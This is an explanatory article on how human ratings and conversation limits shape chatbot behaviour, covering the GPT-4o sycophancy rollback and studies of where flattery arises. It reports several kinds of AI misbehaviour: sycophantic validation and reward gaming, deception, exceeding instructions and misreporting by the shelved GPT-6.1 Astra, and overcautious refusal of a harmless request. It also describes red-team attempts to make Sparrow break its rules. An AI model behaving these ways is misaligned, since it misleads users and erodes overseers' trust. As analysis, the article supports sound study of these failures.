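# Human ratings and conversation limits as ways to control chatbot behaviour

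## How human ratings train a chatbot and how a conversation can be limited

A chatbot is a program that holds conversations with people in ordinary language. Nearly all widely used chatbots today run on large language models, neural networks that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. These models can answer questions, draft letters and keep someone company. They can also invent facts, wander off the subject, insult users or encourage them to do something dangerous. The companies that build chatbots have two main ways of preventing this.

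Developers train the model on people's ratings of its replies, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They also limit the conversation, for example with a maximum number of messages, a time limit or a rule for ending the exchange when it turns bad. These limits are one kind of guardrail, a restriction placed on a model in use without changing its training. Training changes how likely the model is to give each possible reply to a given piece of text, while a limit changes only which pieces of text it has to answer. So users can still take a well-trained model into a conversation unlike any that its raters saw, and a strict limit does not prevent a bad first reply.

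### From example replies to a reward

Language models start out as base models, which have learned only to continue text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised November 2026) gives the example of a base model that is asked about the capital of France and responds with more questions, about Germany and then Italy, because that continues the pattern. Training a base model to answer questions takes several stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3, its large base model at the time. The result was InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT and still the clearest example of the method.

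OpenAI began with example replies, written by about 40 contractors it hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose people who scored well on a screening test that measured, among other things, their ability to spot harmful text. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some they had written themselves. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to make those answers more probable. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, shows a model what a good answer looks like but not which of two plausible answers is worse.

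The contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt from best to worst, for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields many comparisons, since four replies contain six pairs and nine contain 36. Judging replies is also easier than writing them, because most people can tell which of two explanations is clearer even if they couldn't write the clearer one themselves.

People cannot rank every reply that a model writes during training, so OpenAI trained a second network to predict their rankings. This is the reward model. It takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number, the reward. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, connects these numbers to people's choices. If reply A has reward *r*<sub>A</sub> and reply B has reward *r*<sub>B</sub>, then

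$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

When two replies have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a reward gap of 1, a rater will prefer the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time, with a gap of 2 about 88%, and with a gap of 3 about 95%. Engineers adjust the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the reply the rater chose. If the model scored that reply 1 higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scored it 1 lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger.

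The formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two replies. Adding ten to every reward changes none of the predictions, so a reward of 2 has no meaning on its own, and no point on the scale marks where a reply becomes acceptable. Lambert similarly observes that the winning reply in a comparison is often only better than its rivals, not correct in any absolute sense. If a rater compares four poor replies to a distressed user, one of them still wins.

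In the last stage, reinforcement learning, OpenAI had the model write replies to about 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each reply, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation made the model more likely to produce replies with high scores. No person needs to read the replies at this stage, and the reward model is extrapolating when it scores a kind of reply that no rater ever saw.

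### The penalty for moving away from the starting point

The method tends to go wrong when the reward model has to extrapolate. If training pushes hard enough for a higher score, the chatbot starts to produce replies that the reward model scores wrongly, and the score keeps rising while the replies get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Lambert reproduces an early demonstration by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which split a set of comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. Anthropic then optimised a chatbot against the first reward model and used the second as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first no longer carried over to the second. In finished chatbots, the symptoms include padding, stock phrases, needless apologies and unjustified confidence.

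The usual defence is a penalty for moving away from the model that supervised fine-tuning produced. Training then looks for the policy π (the model's probabilities over replies *y* to a prompt *x*) that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average reward. The right-hand term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the starting model π<sub>ref</sub>. This divergence is the average, over the new model's own replies, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each reply has become, and it is zero when nothing has changed. The developers choose the weight β, and a larger β keeps the new model closer to the starting model.

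This objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each reply's starting probability by *e* to the power of its reward divided by β, then divides by the total *Z* so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a message has only two possible replies. Reply A has reward 2, and the starting model writes it 10% of the time. Reply B has reward 1, and the starting model writes it 90% of the time. With β = 1, the weight of A is 0.1 × *e*², about 0.74, and the weight of B is 0.9 × *e*, about 2.45, so A's share of the total is 23%. With β = 0.2, the exponents are 10 and 5 and the weights are about 2,203 and 134, so A's share rises to 94%.

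Training at β = 1 leaves the better reply, A, at only 23% because the penalty for moving further from the original model would outweigh the extra reward. Always writing A would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of ln 10, about 2.3, for a net score of −0.3. Leaving the model unchanged would score 1.1, and the 23% policy scores slightly higher, at about 1.16. With a reward gap of 1, raters would choose A about 73% of the time. At β = 1 the model writes A much less often than that, because it rarely wrote A before training. At β = 0.2 it writes A much more often, so a modest majority among raters can turn into nearly uniform behaviour in the chatbot.

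Because the solution multiplies starting probabilities, any reply that was possible at the start remains possible under the solution. If the starting model writes a harmful reply 1% of the time, and that reply's reward is 5 points below that of every other reply, its frequency at β = 1 falls to about one in 15,000. A service that answered ten million such messages would still send the harmful reply several hundred times. Real training only approximates the formula, since nobody can add up *Z* over all possible replies, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

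*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rearranges the same equation to express the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities. The unknown *Z* cancels out when two replies are compared, so a developer can train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Both methods use the same human judgements, including any flaws in them.

### What InstructGPT's raters got

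The method worked very well by the raters' own standard. OpenAI's labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely picked up the quirks of the people who trained it. When answers had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

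InstructGPT's record on harm is more mixed. It wrote about 25% fewer toxic replies than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text InstructGPT was considerably more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the models' greatest limitation is that they usually follow an instruction even when doing so could cause harm. The labelling may have contributed, because labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training, and OpenAI asked them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. If raters reward a model for following instructions, it will probably learn to follow harmful ones too. The researchers similarly suspect that a smaller fault, InstructGPT's habit of hedging over simple questions, arose partly because they had told labellers to reward humility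 about uncertain facts.

The raters also often disagreed. Any two of them agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and the reward model predicted their choices with 72% accuracy, about as well as one rater predicts another. Most comparisons were judged by only one contractor because of the cost, so the data seldom shows where raters would have disagreed. The feedback came from a few dozen contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who followed instructions that OpenAI had written.

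### Sparrow's separate ratings for rules

Asking people which reply they prefer may not make clear which replies are harmful, so an obvious remedy is to ask about harm directly. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried this the same year with Sparrow, a research chatbot that could search the internet. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) describes two kinds of human judgement. In one, participants saw several replies to the same question and chose the one they liked best. In the other, DeepMind gave participants a list of rules and asked them to talk Sparrow into breaking one. The rules forbade threats, hateful or insulting comments and pretending to be a person, among other things.

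The participants judged each rule separately, and DeepMind trained a second reward model on those judgements to detect when a reply broke a rule. It then used the scores from both reward models in reinforcement learning. Deciding whether a reply contains a threat is a narrower task for a rater than deciding which of two replies is better overall. The deliberate attacks also produce examples of failures that seldom occur in ordinary conversation.

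After Sparrow was trained, participants who tried to trick it into breaking a rule still succeeded 8% of the time, about a third as often as with DeepMind's original dialogue model. This probably overstates how often ordinary users would see Sparrow break a rule. But a determined user could try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, eight attempts would give roughly even odds of at least one success. Sparrow also sometimes gave off-topic answers. The published examples of its rules do not address this fault, and rule ratings can only target failures that someone has written a rule for.

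### How the practice has changed by 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Developers still begin with supervised fine-tuning, but they use far more examples. According to Lambert, the early recipe used around 10,000, while Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used around a million, most of them synthetic. For mathematics and programming, developers have added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, rather than a human rater, checks whether the answer is right. Several developers now also train a set of specialist models and then distil them into one. DeepSeek V4, a Chinese open model, drew on more than ten specialist models.

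No program can verify whether a reply to a lonely teenager was wise, or whether an airline's assistant should have discussed politics. In such cases, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), the training signal comes mainly from preferences between replies, as in InstructGPT, and from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge applies to a single reply.

The judge is now often another AI model. Anthropic popularised the idea in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares two replies and picks the one that better fits a principle from a written list. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one by a leading AI model costs less than a cent. A statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reports that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation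 and dialogue, but warns that any bias or overconfidence in the AI judge can distort what the chatbot learns.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but a lot of bias. Collecting more data reduces the effect of noise but not of bias, so an AI judge that slightly favours a certain tone will keep favouring it however many comparisons it makes. Language models, for instance, are known to prefer their own replies to those of other models. Companies seem to have concluded that they need both kinds of data, since many still treat human data as a serious commercial advantage, though the balance in the leading chatbots is not public.

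An experiment in *Rubricon* (2026) illustrates the newer practice. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions. A Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored every reply against automatically generated rubrics. At every checkpoint the researchers evaluated, the resulting model scored higher on 500 other prompts than a model trained on a rival method's rubrics. Experts wrote the rubrics for this test, but the same Gemini model applied them. The test is a fair comparison of the two sets of rubrics, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement a doctor would notice.

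### Paid comparisons, thumbs and side-by-side tests

"User feedback" on chatbots can mean several different things. One is ratings from paid workers, who follow written instructions, see alternative replies to the same prompt and can take their time. Some interfaces let them record how strongly they prefer one reply, on a scale of up to eight points, but training commonly reduces this to a win or loss. However, Ouyang and colleagues point out that their labellers could misjudge what a prompt's writer wanted because they had not written it themselves.

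The person who gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the one who asked the question, so they know what it was for. But they see only one reply, have no rating instructions to follow and may never find out whether the answer was true. Most people presumably never click, and those who do are unlikely to be typical. Thumbs data can still be used directly in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that combines this and other reward signals with different weights, covering such matters as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Ratings of any kind may encourage sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

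In a side-by-side test, the user sees two replies to the same message and picks one. This gives a direct comparison by someone with a stake in the answer. The choices can still be noisy, because the replies may be very close in content, as they were in a pair that ChatGPT once showed Lambert. Companies use these choices to train later models, to measure current ones, or both. In an A/B test, the company gives a new version of the model to a small share of its users and compares them as a group with other users to decide whether to release that version. OpenAI lists thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the things it looks at. Usage is the most ambiguous of these measures, because people may spend longer both with a chatbot that serves them well and with one they would be better off leaving.

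### Turns, sessions and context

All of these ratings, from paid comparisons to thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes, normally apply to a single reply. In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, each episode consisted of one prompt, one reply and one score. Chat made up only about 8% of the prompts in its comparison data. Later developers have collected longer conversations. Lambert reports that raters normally compare only the replies to the final prompt in these conversations, but sometimes give a preference at every turn.

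A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it. A session is a conversation that lasts until the user starts a new one or the system clears the history. The context is the text the model can read when it writes a reply.

The context is important because it is a language model's only access to the conversation. Before each reply, software combines the developer's hidden instructions (the system prompt) with all the user's messages and the model's replies so far, marking who wrote what, and the model continues the resulting text. At the twentieth turn, the model is responding to nineteen earlier exchanges as well as the latest message, and its own earlier replies are part of the evidence for how to continue. If it conceded something doubtful at turn four, that concession is still in the text. A gradual change in behaviour as turns accumulate is called drift. Ending the session removes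 the accumulated text, although some products have a memory feature that carries information about the user into the next session.

### Limits by count, by clock and by content

The simplest way to limit a conversation is a turn limit, which ends a session, or a day's use, after a fixed number of turns. It takes little computation because the system doesn't have to understand what anyone has written, and users can't get around it by rewording their messages. Because it ignores content, it also stops a patient tutoring session as readily as a harmful conversation.

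The case for limiting the length of sessions, rather than total use, depends largely on whether the risk of a harmful reply rises as a conversation gets longer. If every reply has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful, a session of 5 turns has a 0.5% chance of containing a harmful reply, and a session of 100 turns has a 9.5% chance. But a user who starts twenty sessions of 5 turns faces the same 9.5% chance, so under these assumptions the limit helps only by making people use the chatbot less. If drift makes each reply riskier as the context fills up, restarting also helps, because it returns the model to the low-risk early turns.

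A company may also limit use by time, by capping a user's daily minutes, closing the service at night or showing a break reminder, which suggests a pause but does not stop the conversation. Time is a poor measure of context length, since one person may fit sixty turns into an hour and another five. It better reflects harms to the user, such as lost sleep or hours away from other people, which can build up even when a rater would give every reply full marks. A reminder is much weaker than a cut-off because it works only if the user heeds it.

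The remaining kind of limit is based on what the conversation contains. A separate classifier, or the chatbot itself, reads the exchange, and if it finds a problem, the system blocks a reply, changes the subject, brings in a human or ends the session. Many chat services already run such safety filters alongside the main model; Lambert names Llama Guard and WildGuard as examples. A content check can trigger on the first message, and it can let a harmless conversation run for hours. It can also detect that a conversation has gone off topic, which a counter or timer cannot.

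The judge in a system that ends conversations makes mistakes. Late in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 declined to help a user who wanted to "kill" the Python processes on a server, an everyday request in computing. Claude 2.1 only refused the request, but a system that ends conversations can misread a word in the same way, with worse consequences for the user. The problem is worse when harmful conversations are rare. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, a judge that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will stop 95 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones. A developer can make the judge less sensitive so that it stops fewer harmless conversations, but it will then miss more harmful ones.

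## The GPT-4o update that was trained on thumbs-up data

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people and agreed with almost anything they proposed. A turn limit or a timer would have done little to help, because this could start with the first reply. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. Journalists later reported some of what those accounts left out.

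### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on X that the model's intelligence and personality had improved. Users quickly started posting screenshots of its responses. In one, a Reddit user proposed a joke business selling excrement on a stick, and ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 (VentureBeat, 2025). It also praised the clarity of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that ChatGPT told another user that a café serving soggy cereal had potential.

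OpenAI said that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company's engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, Altman posted on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and still under way for paying ones.

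Changing the prompt was quick because it required no training, but it was a stopgap. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said in a Reddit Q&A after the rollback that system prompts are too blunt to make a model reliably good at things like disagreeing gracefully. OpenAI also had an existing rule against flattery in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. But a written rule affects a chatbot only to the extent that training rewards the model for following it, and training had also started to reward answers that users gave a thumbs-up.

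### How a second score can change the winner

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs data to OpenAI's existing ones. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not publish the weights of the reward signals, say what the primary signal consisted of, or report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

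An example with invented scores shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid reply or a flattering one. The candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on thumbs, while the flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is

$$r = r_{\text{primary}} + w \, r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

where *w* is the weight on thumbs. The candid reply leads by 0.2 on the primary signal and trails by 0.5 on thumbs, so the flattering reply wins once *w* exceeds 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The last column of the table applies the formula for the ideal trained model, assuming that the starting model writes the two replies equally often and that β, the penalty for moving away from it, is 0.1.

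| Weight on thumbs | Candid reply's total | Flattering reply's total | Flattering share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 73% |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 95% |

Flattery more than doubles, from 12% to 27%, while the candid reply still has the higher total. A developer who checks only which total is higher would therefore miss the early part of the change.

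The same scores show how two changes can each pass a test alone but fail it when combined. With a thumbs weight of 0.3 and the primary signal at full strength, the candid reply wins 0.92 to 0.87. If another change cuts the primary signal's weight to 0.7 and there is no thumbs signal, the candid reply still wins, 0.56 to 0.42. With both changes, the flattering reply wins 0.69 to 0.68. Something like this may be what OpenAI meant when it wrote of changes "tipping the scales" in combination.

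Meta has published the reward weights from a similar system. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply, which happens to about one reply in a thousand. The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, both judged by reward models trained on experts' ratings. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3.

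The helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%, and safety scores fell too. The scale has no natural zero, so the size of these falls is hard to interpret, but the direction is clear enough. The most visible change for users was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counter this.

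At the higher weight, the model also learned to say goodbye more often, because users often give a heart as they leave. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to receive a heart. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said goodbye at every turn to a user who had not asked to leave. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. The GPT-4o update, by contrast, tended to try to keep people talking. Both companies rewarded approval but got different side effects, which suggests that developers can't easily predict the side effects just from knowing that a signal measures approval.

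### Why the checks did not stop the release

OpenAI had tested the update with offline tests, safety tests, hands-on testing by its own experts and a trial with a small share of users. The update generally did well on the offline tests, which are fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so good results were no evidence that the update wasn't sycophantic. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as models that mirror users and users who come to rely on models emotionally, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

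The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A user who is praised for a bad business plan usually fits neither category, and testers couldn't tell whether the praise was dangerous without knowing what the user planned to do next. OpenAI was also working on tests for invented facts and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block a release. It reserved red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, for the most advanced models and risky new products, and it had expected this update to be fairly subtle.

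The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. In what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talk to a model at length and judge whether it behaves as it should. Some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Employees told the New York Times about more specific concerns. A member of the Model Behavior team recalled telling the company that the candidate, known internally as HH, felt off, and the team found it too eager to keep the conversation going and too validating. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal testing, but the employees' account makes the release harder to excuse.

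Despite these doubts, HH stood out in OpenAI's A/B test. Engineers had made many candidate updates and picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety to try on users. According to four employees, users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the intuition of a few experts and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

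The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn them. If training teaches a chatbot to flatter because people reward flattery, a test that counts the same rewards will record an improvement. Meta's results show how closely a training score can match a test result. Across ten earlier models that had not been trained for hearts, the average score from Meta's heart-predicting reward model had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues reasonably treat this as a success, since it lets them predict how users will react, and they recommend using the score only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Picking the most popular of several candidates also selects for approval again after training. The vibe checks were subjective, but they didn't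 depend on whether users had enjoyed the reply.

### What the complaints caught and what they missed

User feedback also exposed the failure, faster than anything else and more clearly than any internal check. Over the weekend, OpenAI monitored early usage and other signals, including this feedback, and decided to act about three days after the rollout began.

Users liked the model in the trial and mocked it a few days later, but these were different kinds of feedback. A thumbs-up or a preference usually concerns one reply, and a person who is told that their plan is brilliant has no obvious reason to object. On Reddit and X, people could see that ChatGPT was calling everyone's plan brilliant. They could also explain what was wrong, and some fed the model absurd ideas to see whether it would reject any of them. The people who complained were not a representative sample, and Jang acknowledged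 that some users had enjoyed the outgoing, emoji-filled personality. But a few people who test a model hard may be more useful for finding faults than the average rating from many users.

This worked because the flattery was crude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, argued at the time that people were talking about sycophancy only because GPT-4o flattered them so clumsily, and that later models would do it too skilfully for people to notice.

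The version that OpenAI restored is some evidence for this. It was a late-March update, known internally as GG, and Altman had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG drew much less ridicule and became the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

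GG's behaviour also makes it unlikely that the new thumbs signal was the whole cause. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), describes an older and broader reliance on users' preferences. In passages that ziyunli has reproduced online, people involved in the training say that ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. OpenAI called this "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily in this way did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked them. Engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe. OpenAI's early assessment is therefore a better explanation of why the model got worse in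 April than of why it was already bad in March. Experiments that vary only the ratings are a better guide to how far ratings cause sycophancy.

### The promises and the end of GPT-4o

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and to offer users a choice of personalities and more chances to test models before release. In a fuller account on 2 May, it said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its experts' impressions, announce even subtle updates and sometimes run an early trial with volunteers. It also committed to a rule that, had it been in place, should have stopped the April update: problems with personality, deception, reliability or invented facts would be reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B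 test looked good and the only evidence was a proxy measure or an expert's impression.

Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a click, but it is harder to measure. Meta found that a model for predicting hearts was fairly easy to train, but that very slow signals, such as whether a user keeps using the product, can be much harder to model. Retention is also as ambiguous as any other measure of usage.

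In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Many users found it cold, and after a strong backlash the company soon gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said it did so because newer models now had the warmth that people had asked for and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates the demand, because by then only subscribers could use the model and they had to pick it from a submenu for each new chat. According to a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, people briefed on the decision said OpenAI also removed GPT-4o because it had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. That potential for harm was by then the subject of lawsuits over users in crisis.

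The protests were large for a product with so few remaining users. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reported that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model. #keep4o (2026), the campaign against the retirement, called it a "calculated breach of trust" in a press release. Some users started to build their own versions, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They could do this partly because OpenAI still sold access to GPT-4o through its API, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms.

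These users were also giving feedback, and they based it on months of use rather than a quick reaction to one reply. They wanted to keep the model. So collecting opinions over a longer period would not necessarily have led OpenAI to a less sycophantic chatbot. The company partly accommodated these users. It says their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendly style and adjust the warmth and enthusiasm. This is probably better than giving everyone the personality that gets the most thumbs-up ratings. But the people a very agreeable chatbot would harm most may well be among those who turn the warmth up.

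### User feedback and launch decisions since then

OpenAI continued to use user feedback after April 2025. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" because the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Altman told staff in December to make "better use of user signals" and to aim for the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between two models' replies. Tangermann took this to mean increasing engagement even if sycophancy also increased. The instruction alone doesn't establish that, because "better use" could include giving a signal less weight where it misleads. The weight of user feedback in OpenAI's current models is not public.

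Firmer evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop its release came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Prokerala's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model also fell short in how it "communicates back to the user" about its work.

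In early 2025 OpenAI tracked deception but did not normally delay a launch because of it, so this is a real change. It also now appears to be part of the company's procedure. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released earlier that September, lists an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

GPT-6.1 Astra is still an easier case than the April 2025 GPT-4o update. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did will annoy many of its users, so user ratings and safety tests would often support the same decision. In 2025, OpenAI promised to hold back a model if its own experts thought the personality was wrong, even if users preferred it. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not clearly require OpenAI to overrule its users in this way.

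## Experiments on whether ratings make chatbots flatter

OpenAI did not report a separate test of the thumbs data, but researchers elsewhere have tried to isolate the causes of sycophancy in other models. The usual explanation is that people sometimes prefer an agreeable reply to a correct one, that a reward model learns this preference, and that training against the reward model strengthens it.

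This explanation comes mainly from an Anthropic paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers found sycophancy in five leading assistants and then analysed about 15,000 human comparisons of replies. Agreement with the user's stated beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply a person would choose. They also tested the reward model used for Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a well-written reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. People usually preferred the truth when the correction came with a helpful explanation, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

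Sharma and colleagues attributed sycophancy only partly to ratings. When they selected replies that scored highly with the Claude 2 reward model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Their models were also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Later papers often repeated the point about ratings without testing the earlier stages of training.

### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

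The first part of the explanation, that people reward agreement, is well supported. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 participants talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their own lives.

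Participants rated replies that took their side 9 to 15% higher in quality, and said they were 13% more likely to come back for similar advice. The same replies left them 25 to 62% more convinced that they had been right and 10 to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Making the tone friendlier or more neutral did not change the replies' effect on people's judgement of the dispute.

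The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often read "neutral" replies as approval. They compared endorsing replies only with disapproving ones. People unsurprisingly prefer being told they are right to being told they are wrong, and the gap in ratings might have been smaller with a balanced reply. Cheng and colleagues also didn't train a model on these ratings, so their results establish an incentive for sycophancy but not how much of it training produces.

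### Sycophancy at each stage of training

To find out when sycophancy appears, researchers need copies of a model saved after each stage of training, which commercial developers rarely release. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three small open model families whose developers do release them: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). They ran three tests on every saved copy.

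SycEval asks a model mathematical and medical questions, then disputes its correct answers. The challenges range from simple disagreement to invented citations, and the score is the share of challenges that make the model switch to a wrong answer. The Perez test describes a user's background and beliefs, asks the model for its view on a question of philosophy, politics or language research, and measures how often the model sides with the user. ELEPHANT covers personal advice, and its score averages how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

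| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
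| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
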